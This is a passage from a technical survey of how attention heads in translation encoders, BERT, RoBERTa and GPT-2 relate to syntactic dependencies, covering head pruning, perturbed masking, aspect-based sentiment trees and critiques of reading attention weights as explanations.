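| Subject to verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb to object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

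The object heads are the best evidence so far that a translation encoder tracks a grammatical relation. Their lead of 32 to 37 points on news can't come from always attending a fixed distance away. The adjective heads improve little on the positional rule, especially on subtitles.

Subjects are much easier to find in the network trained on subtitles than in the one trained on news. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because a Russian verb has to agree with its subject, and the subtitles contain a more even mix of "I", "you" and third-person subjects. In the news data, 91% of subjects are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles. If that's right, the network learns to link verbs and subjects from the translation task itself. But subtitle sentences are also much shorter, averaging 8 tokens instead of 24, which leaves fewer wrong words to choose from. Shorter sentences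 probably also explain why the baseline rises from 35% to 45%. Comparing the three target languages didn't show whether agreement is the cause, and Voita and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about the effect of richer word forms.

The accuracies also show only how often a verb attends to its object when it has one, while a parser must recognize when a verb has no object. Every row of an attention table has a largest weight, so a verb without an object still attends to some word. Without a parse, someone reading the table couldn't tell which of these links connect a verb to its object.

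### Removing heads

A head that tracks objects could still be useless to the translation, so Voita and colleagues also removed heads. They multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ that was the same for every sentence, and continued training with an added penalty for open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

The first term is the usual translation error. The sum is the expected number of gates that aren't fully closed, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Counting open gates directly would give no slope for gradient descent, so during training each gate is a random number between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts these probabilities. After training, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed, and the network could run without the closed heads.

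When Voita and colleagues pruned attention heads only in the encoder, removing 38 of the 48 lowered BLEU by 0.15 on the news data. On the subtitle data, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Heads with a recognisable function were removed last. With 17 heads left on the subtitle data, the encoder still had heads for every function the team had identified.

They then let the method remove heads from all three kinds of attention. The table shows the results on the news data, along with those of networks trained from random parameters without those heads.

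| Encoder heads | Cross-attention heads | Decoder self-attention heads | BLEU trained from scratch | BLEU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 | – |
| 14 | 30 | 31 | 29.47 | 29.62 |
| 12 | 25 | 21 | 28.95 | 29.36 |
| 8 | 15 | 13 | 28.56 | 29.06 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | 28.41 | 28.90 |

Pruning removes heads fastest from the encoder and leaves the most in cross-attention. A network with only five encoder heads left can lose less than one BLEU point. Most links between source words therefore seem dispensable. If Raganato and Tiedemann's networks behave the same way, that would include nearly all the attention tables they turned into trees.

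The survival of the syntactic heads is evidence of use, with two reservations. First, the rest of the encoder kept training while the heads disappeared, so other parts could take over the lost work. Voita and colleagues saw this happen when positional heads began to track dependencies as well. The experiment shows which jobs a small encoder needs, which may differ from what the original one relied on. Second, removing a head removes everything it does. The loss can't be assigned to the links between verbs and objects unless the head does nothing else. (A later section asks how much a single large weight matters, and whether fixed patterns could replace the learned ones.)

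### The best head and the typical head

Most of the scores above are for the best of many heads, chosen with the same treebank or parser used to score it. This exaggerates the result in two ways.

The smaller problem is that some heads may beat the chain by chance. The English test set has roughly 20,000 words, so a UAS of 35% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If twenty heads were equally good, the best would beat their true score by about 0.6 points by chance. Fifteen of the 16 heads that beat the chain in Raganato and Tiedemann's seven networks do so by one point or less, so some of those leads are probably due to chance. The English-to-Chinese head's lead of 3.8 points is too large for chance to explain.

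That head's score is a poor guide to the rest of the network, however. The median head in the same encoder scores 15.0%, only five points above random weights. A randomly chosen attention table would most likely give a poor tree, and choosing a better one requires annotated sentences. Studies that use a different head for each relation also need annotation to select the heads. Together, the selected heads can give a fairly good picture of English grammar, but that picture depends partly on the annotation.

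Mareček and Rosa tried to pick out the syntactic heads by starting with none and repeatedly adding the head that most improved precision on the first 100 test sentences. The best sets had 18 to 32 of the 96 heads and raised F1 by 3 to 10 points. But the final scores covered all 1,000 sentences, including the 100 used for selection, and they warned that the gains were probably somewhat inflated. They also pointed out that choosing heads this way brings the researcher's idea of a good phrase into a method designed to work without one.

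Estimates of how many heads are syntactic vary with the definition of "syntactic". In the survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček, the share is 0% to 8% for Raganato and Tiedemann's networks, 15% to 19% for Voita and colleagues' and 19% to 33% for the balustrade encoders. To count as syntactic, a head had to produce a whole tree better than a chain in the first case, capture a single relation in the second, and only belong to the best-scoring set in the third. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the networks.

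### Whether translation teaches the pattern

If these links came from training on translation, networks trained on other tasks should have fewer of them. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared tasks while holding the text and the type of network constant. They trained LSTMs to translate English into German, predict words from those before or after them, produce the next sentence, or reproduce the input. They froze the networks and trained a classifier to predict grammatical tags from each word's vector.

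One set of tags was parts of speech, and the other was 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word can combine with its neighbours, so predicting them comes close to parsing. Networks trained to predict words in both directions did best on both sets, and networks trained to translate came second. Word-prediction networks trained on 1 million sentences did better than translation networks trained on 5 million.

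The ranking of the tasks is probably reliable because the text was the same, but the absolute scores are less impressive than they look. When the classifier was trained on all the tagged sentences, an untrained LSTM was only 3 points behind the best network on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. Zhang and Bowman think the classifier memorised which tags go with which neighbouring words. With 1% of the tagged data, the untrained LSTM scored lower than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Raganato and Tiedemann's 93.2% for parts of speech also warrants caution because they reported no untrained encoder for comparison.

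The experiment tested vectors in LSTMs, not attention in Transformers. BERT, which isn't trained on translation, offers a rough comparison for attention. Htut and colleagues, whose results for objects and adjectives appear in the first section, also reported that BERT's best head found 60.7% of subject links, compared with 40.4% from always guessing the most common distance. For adverbs, the figures were 62.6% and 57.6%. Ignoring direction, BERT has the same strengths as the translation encoders, with large leads over position for subjects and objects and small ones for adjectives and adverbs. Its higher scores don't show that word prediction is better training for this than translation, because BERT is much larger and has 384 heads to choose from instead of 48.

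The whole dependency trees read from BERT were no better than those from the translation encoders. In most cases they were slightly better than a right-branching chain. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has heads that specialize in some relations, but no single head that parses the whole sentence.

Training BERT further on two classification tasks, one of which was textual entailment, hardly changed the overall pattern of links. Entailment training raised the score for clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%, but all the percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27. The treebank probably has only 27 clausal subjects, so the gain would be four of them.

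Specialised heads can form without translation training, so finding them in a translation encoder doesn't show that translation requires them. Training on a task that depends on combining words correctly may be enough to produce them. The subtitle results suggest that translation could still affect which relations get a head, but testing this would require Transformers of the same size trained on the same sentences for different tasks.

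### Attention before and after training to parse

Perhaps no head parses whole sentences because attention tables can't represent a good tree, or because a good tree doesn't help with these tasks. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested these explanations with a multilingual version of BERT. They extracted trees from its 144 heads in 18 languages, trained the model to parse, and then extracted trees again.

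Before looking for a tree, they multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction. If "not" attends to "good" with 0.7 and "good" attends to "not" with 0.5, the pair gets 0.35. A link therefore needs some weight in both directions, and the scores ignore direction. The table gives the best head's percentage score in six of the languages, beside a baseline that links all neighbouring words.

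| Language | Neighbouring words | Before parser training | After parser training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| Hindi | 46 | 48 | 72 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |

Before parser training, the best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, by 11 points in English but only one point in French and Chinese. The results for single relations are stronger. Always guessing the most common distance finds 39% of subjects in English but only 10% in Hindi, where objects and other words often come between the subject and the verb. A single head found 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, which it could not have done by tracking position alone.

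Training to parse raised most scores by 20 points or more, so a single table can evidently hold a fairly good tree. But the scores after training are too high, because Ravishankar and colleagues trained the network for 20 passes over the same treebank sentences they then used to score its attention. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing those sentences. They tested the finished parser on other treebanks, but did not test the trees in its attention there.

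They also repeated the training while allowing only some of the parameters to change. Training only the value matrices raised the English score to 64%, nearly as much as training only the queries (66%) and more than training only the keys (53%). This surprised Ravishankar and colleagues, since queries and keys determine the attention weights in their own layer. A likely reason is that values change the vectors that the next layer receives, and so change its queries and keys even if the matrices that produce them stay the same. The best head after training only the values was in the last layer, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, a tree in one head's attention weights can come from the layers below it.

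### Decoder-only language models

In a decoder-only model such as GPT, a word can attend to itself and to earlier words but not to later ones, so half of each attention table is empty. Scores therefore depend on whether the attending word is counted as the dependent or the governor. In "The film was not good", all four dependents come before their governors. A decoder-only model can score 100% on this sentence if the attending word counts as the governor, but it scores 0% if the attending word counts as the dependent, whatever the model has learned. A study that doesn't allow for this will mostly measure word order.

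Limisiewicz and Mareček report that Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each GPT-2 attention head's total weight falls on pairs of words joined by a dependency. The share was highest in the fourth and fifth layers. Upper layers matched subjects better, while lower layers matched shorter relations, such as those of articles and auxiliary verbs. This measure needs a baseline, since a head that always attends to the previous word would also put a lot of its weight on dependencies.

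*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) tries to explain why heads specialise. It argues that the total length of the keys over all heads mainly determines how many relations attention can represent. Dividing that length among several heads reduces interference between relations, but heads that are too small can't represent a relation well. Vaswani and colleagues' translation results fit this account. With the total length fixed at 512, BLEU was 24.9 for one head, 25.8 for 8 or 16 heads and 25.4 for 32.

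The 2025 paper also cites new experiments that used a learned gate for each head, much as Voita and colleagues did, and found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. If so, a label such as "object head" may be accurate only for some sentences.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the relevant information consists of a known number of hidden features. After training, roughly one head per feature was enough, and removing the others did little harm. Ordinary softmax also made the attention tables noisy, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing relevant to attend to. A variant that lets the sum fall below 1 reduced the noise.

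Four heads surviving pruning in a subtitle encoder don't imply that the task needs four relations. The two numbers would roughly match if real networks worked like the simplified model, but that model has no words or grammar, and Voita and colleagues found single heads that tracked several relations at once. The model's finding of unavoidable noise applies more readily to real text, where a head that tracks objects must still attend to some token when a verb has no object.

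## Word connections in Transformers tuned for sentiment

Aspect-based sentiment classification depends more on links between particular words than ordinary sentiment classification does. The network receives a sentence and one thing mentioned in it, the aspect, and classifies the opinion about that thing alone. In "great food but the service was dreadful", the correct label is positive for "food" and negative for "service". Since the sentence is the same in both cases, a network that labels both correctly must somehow connect "food" to "great" and "service" to "dreadful".

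Both connections are dependencies in Universal Dependencies, but they run in opposite directions, since "great" depends on "food" and "service" depends on "dreadful". In other sentences, the useful connection isn't a dependency. In "The menu offers great dishes", the path from "menu" to "great" has three links because it runs through "offers" and "dishes".

### Early attention pictures

*Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) displayed such connections as attention weights over the words of a restaurant review. The network learns a vector for each of five general aspects, such as food and service, and computes one row of weights for the chosen aspect. The largest weights for "service" fall on "fastest delivery times" in one sentence, and the largest for "food" fall on "tasteless" and "too sweet" in another. Because the two examples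 use different sentences, they don't show whether the weights change when only the aspect changes.

In the simpler of their two attention networks, the weights can't move. According to the printed equations, word t gets the score

w₁ᵀ tanh(W_h h_t) + w₂ᵀ tanh(W_v v)

where h_t is the word's LSTM vector, v is the aspect's vector, and the other symbols are learned parameters. The second term is the same for every word, and softmax ignores any amount added to all the scores. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do scores of 6 and 7. The aspect therefore has no effect on the weights, and since it enters this network nowhere else, it has no effect on the verdict either.

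This network still classified 83.1% of 973 test cases correctly. A plain LSTM that wasn't given the aspect reached 82.0%, and a version that also feeds the aspect's vector into the LSTM with every word reached 84.0%. Evidently, few reviews in this dataset give opposite verdicts on two aspects, so a network can score well without many correct links.

### Influence measured by masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, proposed a way to measure how much one word affects another inside BERT. The method has two steps:

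1. Replace word i with BERT's mask symbol and record the vector that BERT computes at position i.
2. Mask word j as well and record the vector at position i again.

The influence of word j on word i is the distance between the two vectors:

f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(i masked) − hᵢ(i and j masked)‖

Suppose masking "service" in the example gives the vector (2, 1). If also masking "dreadful" changes the vector to (0.5, −1), the influence is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If masking "great" instead changes it to (1.7, 0.6), the influence is only √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer. Repeating this for every pair gives a table whose rows and columns are the words of the sentence, which a spanning tree algorithm can turn into a tree. A 20-word sentence requires 210 masked inputs.

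Perturbed masking measures influence through every route from one position to the other, including routes through other words, so no single number in the network corresponds to f(i, j). A large attention weight barely raises f(i, j) if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. However, the method measures the effect on a word's vector, not on the predicted sentiment. It can also miss a word whose information is available elsewhere. In "slow, really slow service", masking one "slow" may change little because the other remains.

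On 1,000 English sentences, the trees from BERT had a UAS of 41.7%, compared with 35.0% for a right-branching chain and 10.2% for an untrained BERT. Wu and colleagues took the root from the annotation in all cases. The 41.7% comes from Eisner's algorithm, which finds the best tree without crossing links. With the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, BERT's score was 33.2%, lower than the chain's.

They then gave the trees to a sentiment classifier that weights each word by its distance from the aspect in the tree. Accuracy on restaurant reviews was 81.2% with BERT's trees, 81.0% with a parser's and 80.8% with chains. On laptop reviews it was 76.0%, 76.1% and 74.4%. The results for BERT's trees and the parser's differ by about three test cases on restaurants and one on laptops, so the two were about equally useful to this classifier. But the experiment doesn't show that either is necessary, because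 distance in the sentence, without any tree, gave 81.1% on restaurants and 75.2% on laptops.

### Trees from RoBERTa before and after tuning

Wu and colleagues extracted trees from BERT without first training it on sentiment. In *Does syntax matter?*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) examined what such training changes in BERT and in RoBERTa, which has the same design but trains only on predicting masked words. They tuned each network by adding a small classifier and continuing training on aspect labels. Perturbed masking and the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then gave them trees from before and after tuning. They took the trees from the 11th of 12 layers because it gave the best results on held-out training data, so the choice of layer already favored trees that were useful for the task.

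The three English datasets contain restaurant reviews (3,608 training and 1,120 test cases), laptop reviews (2,328 and 638) and tweets (6,248 and 692), with positive, negative and neutral labels. Dai and colleagues gave each set of trees to three classifiers:

- The graph classifier passes information along the links of the tree.
- The distance classifier weights words by how many links separate them from the aspect, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.
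- The re-rooted classifier attaches every word directly to the aspect and labels each new link with the old grammatical relation or the old distance.

All three start from word vectors that are the same in every sentence, so RoBERTa contributes only the tree. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) of the graph, distance and re-rooted classifiers, in that order, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the tree | Restaurants | Laptops | Tweets |
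|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.9 / 80.8 / 80.5 | 74.0 / 73.4 / 74.1 | 72.0 / 71.2 / 73.4 |
| Parser | 81.4 / 80.9 / 82.1 | 75.5 / 75.9 / 76.5 | 72.4 / 72.1 / 74.6 |
| RoBERTa before tuning | 81.2 / 81.2 / 81.4 | 74.8 / 74.0 / 75.4 | 72.8 / 72.1 / 73.8 |
| RoBERTa after tuning | 82.3 / 82.4 / 82.8 | 76.3 / 77.0 / 77.4 | 73.8 / 73.8 / 75.4 |

The tuned trees outperform the parser's in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, or 5 to 17 test cases. Each lead is small, but nine in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. The re-rooted classifier also gives the parser an advantage, because trees from RoBERTa have no relation labels.

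The lead is less secure than it looks in the table, though. The re-rooted classifier's original designers had reported 83.3%, 77.4% and 75.6% with a parser's trees, higher than Dai and colleagues got when they ran it themselves. The tuned trees are behind those scores on restaurants and tweets and level with them on laptops. Tuned BERT also did worse than tuned RoBERTa, and its trees beat the parser's in only four of the nine comparisons.

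Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on restaurant reviews in Dutch, French and Spanish, using XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The tuned trees again had the highest accuracy for every classifier and language, 0.2 to 1.9 points above the parser's trees. They note that the results depend on the parser's quality, which may be lower for these languages. It may also be lower for English tweets, which have casual grammar.

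### The shift toward opinion words

To find out how tuning changes the trees, Dai and colleagues measured the share of links that join neighbouring words and the average number of links between an aspect and the sentiment words in its sentence. They calculated this distance once with a fixed list of 46 words that are frequent in Amazon reviews, and once with only annotated pairs of an aspect and its own opinion word. The annotated pairs exist only for restaurants and laptops, so each of these has two distances below.

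| Source of the tree | Neighbouring links (%): restaurants / laptops / tweets | Distance: restaurants | Distance: laptops | Distance: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 / 100 / 100 | 7.49, 6.06 | 6.48, 5.97 | 7.90 |
| Parser | 50.9 / 50.0 / 50.9 | 4.46, 3.19 | 3.77, 3.13 | 4.26 |
| RoBERTa before tuning | 70.2 / 70.5 / 72.2 | 5.05, 3.61 | 4.49, 3.67 | 5.39 |
| RoBERTa after tuning | 50.6 / 48.0 / 48.5 | 3.56, 2.92 | 3.35, 2.88 | 3.55 |

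Before tuning, about 70% of RoBERTa's links join neighbouring words, which explains why its trees are often only slightly more useful than chains. Tuning lowers the share to about 50% and brings aspects closer to sentiment words than the parser's trees do. BERT changes in the same direction but less consistently. On tweets, its share of neighbouring links falls only from 74.1% to 66.6%.

The tuned trees have almost the same share of links between neighbouring words as the parser's trees, but the links themselves may differ. Two trees can each have half of their links between neighbours and still assign different governors to nearly every word.

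The distances are also ambiguous. The word list leaves out "dreadful" and "delicious" but includes "just", "will", "back" and "although", which rarely express an opinion. The annotated pairs avoid this problem. According to the paper's caption, the paired distance comes first, but the second number is always smaller. One would expect an aspect to be closer to its own opinion word, so the order may be reversed. If it is, tuning shortened the distance in restaurant reviews by 30% for the listed words but by only 19% for the aspect's own opinion word.

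Tuning could produce this pattern simply by making the trees flatter. Suppose every word in "great food but the service was dreadful" attaches to "dreadful". No two words are then more than two links apart, so the average distance to opinion words is short. But "food" is one link from "dreadful" and two from "great", so it is closer to the wrong opinion. A tuned network might produce such trees if it stores the sentence's opinions at many positions, because masking an opinion word would then change the vectors at all of them. Dai and colleagues' example trees show many words linked to sentiment words. Measuring the distance from aspects to words without sentiment would show how much of the change is specific to opinions.

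### Usefulness and grammar

These classifiers worked better with the tuned trees than with the parser's, but a tree can be more useful for sentiment without being more grammatical. In "The menu offers great dishes", a direct link between "menu" and "great" would help a classifier judge the menu but would be grammatically wrong. Dai and colleagues don't score their trees against a treebank, so their experiment doesn't show whether tuning made the trees more or less grammatical.

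The tuned trees also have an unfair advantage over the parser's. They come from a network trained to classify these reviews, and they can encode some of what it learned, such as which words express opinions. Corro and Titov suspected something similar in their formula experiment. A fairer comparison would include a tree that attaches every word to the nearest entry in a good list of opinion words. That tree would be harder to beat than a chain, which puts aspects far from opinion words. If it did as well as RoBERTa's tree, the gain would have little to do with how words combine.

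The results for RoBERTa without any tree further limit how much credit the trees deserve. The table compares tuned RoBERTa with its small classifier against tree-based classifiers that use RoBERTa's vectors instead of fixed ones. For each kind of tree, it shows only the best of the three classifiers, which favours the trees.

| Classifier on RoBERTa | Restaurants (%) | Laptops (%) | Tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
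| No tree | 87.37 | 83.78 | 77.17 |
| Parser's trees | 87.43 | 84.16 | 76.63 |
| Tuned RoBERTa's trees | 87.52 | 84.01 | 77.02 |

With trees, the models classify at most two or three more test cases correctly on restaurants and laptops, and they are less accurate on tweets. The graph classifier loses 2.1 points on laptops when it uses a parser's trees. Among the other languages, Spanish has the largest gain over plain XLM-R, at one point, or seven test cases.

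Plain RoBERTa also scores 4.6 points higher on restaurants and 6.4 higher on laptops than the best classifier that received only its tuned tree. So the tree provides a small part of what RoBERTa contributes to the task. Dai and colleagues attribute the plain network's success to task-oriented syntactic information it already contains. That may be true, but the network would get the same scores if it relied on better word vectors and used little syntax.

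### Learning the tree during sentiment training

Perturbed masking extracts a tree from a tuned network that does not build one. *To be Closer* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a tree-constrained attention layer to BERT, using the matrix-tree calculation described earlier, and trains both on aspect labels. It also adds a term to the training error that favors trees with an aspect word as the root. In a parser's trees, the root is some other word in almost 90% of sentences.

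With this term, the average distance between an aspect and "great" fell from 4.38 links in the parser's trees to 2.81, and for "bad" it fell from 9.44 to 3.89. Without it, the distances were 3.84 and 8.56. Sentiment labels alone therefore had only a small effect, and most of the shift came from specifying where the root should go. A word at the root tends to be near the middle of the tree, so its distance to words that express no opinion probably fell as well.

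The parser's annotation scheme may also contribute to its long distances. Zhou and colleagues used spaCy, whose trees can make "was" the governor of both "food" and "delicious" in "The food was delicious". This puts two links between the aspect and its opinion word, whereas Universal Dependencies puts one.

Zhou and colleagues' full network reached 85.7% on restaurants, 79.7% on laptops and 75.5% on tweets, compared with 85.3%, 77.6% and 73.1% for their plain BERT. Dai and colleagues' plain BERT scored 85.4%, 78.4% and 75.9%. Against those scores, the full network shows no gain on tweets and smaller gains on restaurants and laptops. The choice of baseline therefore matters here about as much as the choice of tree, although the studies aren't strictly comparable because Zhou and colleagues trained on only 90% of the training data.

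### Parser trees and learned trees since 2025

Researchers continue to replace parser trees with links from neural networks. Karimi Zarandi and Mirzaei (2025), in *Perturbed Masking for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, use perturbed masking to supply grammatical and semantic features, and report improvements on the same kinds of reviews and tweets. Aqeel and Setti (2025), in *Semantic Parsing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, argue that dependency trees miss complex relations of meaning. They propose an attention-based "Semantic Parsing Tree" and report better accuracy than conventional models. Crediting such gains to the links would require changing only the tree, as Dai and colleagues did.

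*Large Language Models Enhanced by Plug and Play Syntactic Knowledge* (2025) gives parser trees to large language models through a separate module. The module receives the words within two links of the aspect, along with their grammatical relations. In the example for the aspect "bar service", these words include both "poor", one link away, and "fantastic", two links away. One of these opinions may be about something else, so the model has to use the relations to tell which one describes the bar service.

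*S²IT* (2026) trains language models on tasks about sentence structure before they extract aspects and opinions. Removing these tasks lowered performance significantly. Describing the dependency tree in ordinary language also worked much better than writing the same tree in brackets. How much a parser's tree helps a language model therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents it.

*Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) writes the dependency tree into the prompt as a list of word pairs. For "The food was delicious but the service was slow", the list links "food", "delicious", "service" and "slow" to "was". The list doesn't number the two occurrences of "was", so these four links alone would fit "food" with "slow" just as well as "food" with "delicious". The model has to get the correct pairing from the sentence, which is also in the prompt.

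## Whether a large weight means that the network used the connection

Perturbed masking tests a link by changing the input and recording the effect, but reading an attention table involves no such test. Even if "film" gives "good" a weight of 0.8, "good" may have had almost no influence on "film", because the weight is only one of the factors that determine what "film" receives.

### Positions that hold several words

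In the first layer of a Transformer, each position holds a single word. Attention then mixes the words' vectors, so a head in the second layer already receives mixtures. Mareček and Rosa pointed out this problem when they extracted trees from a translation encoder.

Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at "good" in "The film was not good" consists of 50% "good", 40% "not" and 10% other words. If "film" gives this position a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, it receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 from "good" and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from "not". The table for that layer shows a strong link between "film" and "good". It may show none between "film" and "not", although the negation reached "film" as well. (These figures are invented and ignore everything in the layer except attention.)

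Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT on 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector eⱼ at position j responds to a small change in each input vector xᵢ, and divided by the total response:

share of word i at position j = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
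|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own word (%) | 30.6 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Positions where another word has a larger share (%) | 0 | 18 | 30 |

An even mixture of 58 tokens would give each a 1.7% share, so a position's own word still stands out after the last layer. Brunner and colleagues also identified the original word at 93% of positions after that layer, by applying a learned linear transformation and choosing the closest input word from the same text. It is therefore reasonable to keep calling a position by its original word, such as "good", though a head attending to it also collects a lot of information from other words.

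Mixing can make a tree's score too high or too low. In BERT, the nearest words contribute most to the mixture in every layer, so attention to an article may collect information about the noun beside it, as Tran and Bisk pointed out for their network. A head that attends to the correct governor may also be collecting information mainly about the governor's neighbour. Lower layers are therefore safer to interpret, though some of Raganato and Tiedemann's best trees came from higher ones.

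### Large weights on short vectors

Mareček and Rosa allowed for mixing by carrying the weights up through the layers, but their method treats all the vectors as equally long. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position i as a sum with one term per word:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of word j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measured each word's contribution by the length of its term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5, while "good" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4. The full stop's term has a length of 0.4 and the term for "good" has a length of 0.8, so the full stop contributes half as much even though its weight is four times as large.

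In BERT, vector lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around their average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the marker that BERT adds after each text, large weights tend to go with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation is −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length therefore explains how markers can receive large weights but contribute little, but it does not systematically cancel the weights between ordinary words. It can still change the order of words with similar weights. For example, a word with a weight of 0.35 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.40 if its vector is 22% longer.

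Common words also have shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Articles and auxiliaries therefore tend to contribute less than rarer words with the same weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the correction on word alignment, using five training runs of a German-to-English Transformer. The table gives the average alignment error rates, in per cent, for the layer that aligned words best.

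| Word that the row belongs to | Weights alone | Weights times vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including the vector lengths lowers the error by 5 to 6 points. Assigning each row to the word just read, as in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study, lowers it by 16 to 18 points. With both changes, the Transformer's best layer does slightly better than fast-align (28.4%) but not as well as GIZA++. The other layers are much worse, and the average over all of them is still 60.4%. The best layer for the word just read is also the one with the longest terms, so one can find it without human alignments. For the word about to be written, however, the layer with the longest terms has an error rate of 83.0%.

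These results are for alignment, and we don't yet know whether trees would improve too. The length of a term is also an imperfect measure of influence, since terms of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are both long but add up to zero. The gradient shares in the BERT table have a different weakness. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, a gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a change in a vector, but not how large the vector is.

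### Different weights with the same output

Even if we know a head's exact output, we may not be able to tell which words it attended to. Suppose that in "The film failed", "The" and "film" both have the value vector (1, 2), while "failed" has (4, 0). The table shows two possible rows of weights for "failed".

| Weight on "The" | Weight on "film" | Weight on "failed" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (2.2, 1.2) |
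| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | (2.2, 1.2) |

The first row links the verb to its subject, and the second links it to an article. The rest of the network receives only the output, so this difference does not affect it.

Different weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. If three words have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Brunner and colleagues derived the general condition. With n tokens and value vectors of d numbers, the n weights must satisfy d equations, one for each number in the output, plus one more because they must sum to 1. If n is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so the weights can always shift a little without any becoming negative. If one word already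 has nearly all the weight, however, only a tiny shift may be possible.

In BERT, d is 64, so alternative weights must exist for texts of 66 tokens or more. Most treebank sentences are much shorter. Sentences in Voita and colleagues' news data averaged 24 tokens, and even a translation encoder that divides 512 numbers among 16 heads, 32 each, would need 34 tokens for alternatives to be guaranteed. The length condition matters more for whole reviews. A short sentence can still have alternative weights if some of its value vectors happen to be combinations of others, as in the table.

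*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues overlooked how the length of the keys also constrains the weights. It proposes encoders whose weights are easier to recover from the output. These classified texts as accurately as ordinary encoders, so a network doesn't need ambiguous weights to do well.

Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differs more as texts get longer. It mostly removes the large weights on the separator marker in the middle layers, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. But effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention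 Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, which keeps the weights as probabilities.

An attention table still correctly describes the network's average. If "film" has a weight of 0.5, half of the total weight in that average is on that position. This does not show that the output required a link to "film" rather than to "The".

### Attention as an explanation of sentiment labels

Researchers have debated that last step mostly for classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, and a classifier labels the average. They reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

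They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they always disagree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first version of the paper gives these averages for negative and positive predictions:

| Other measure of importance | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each word | 0.31 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
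| Change when one word is left out | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two rankings order 67% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The weights therefore carry some information about importance, but a word near the top of one ranking can easily be far down the other.

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text to see how much the prediction changed. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to other words, mainly "was", left the output at 0.01, and shuffling typically changed it by only 0.006. Changing the weights had a larger effect in some cases, such as hospital notes in which a word like "diabetic" nearly determines the label. Still, Jain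 and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

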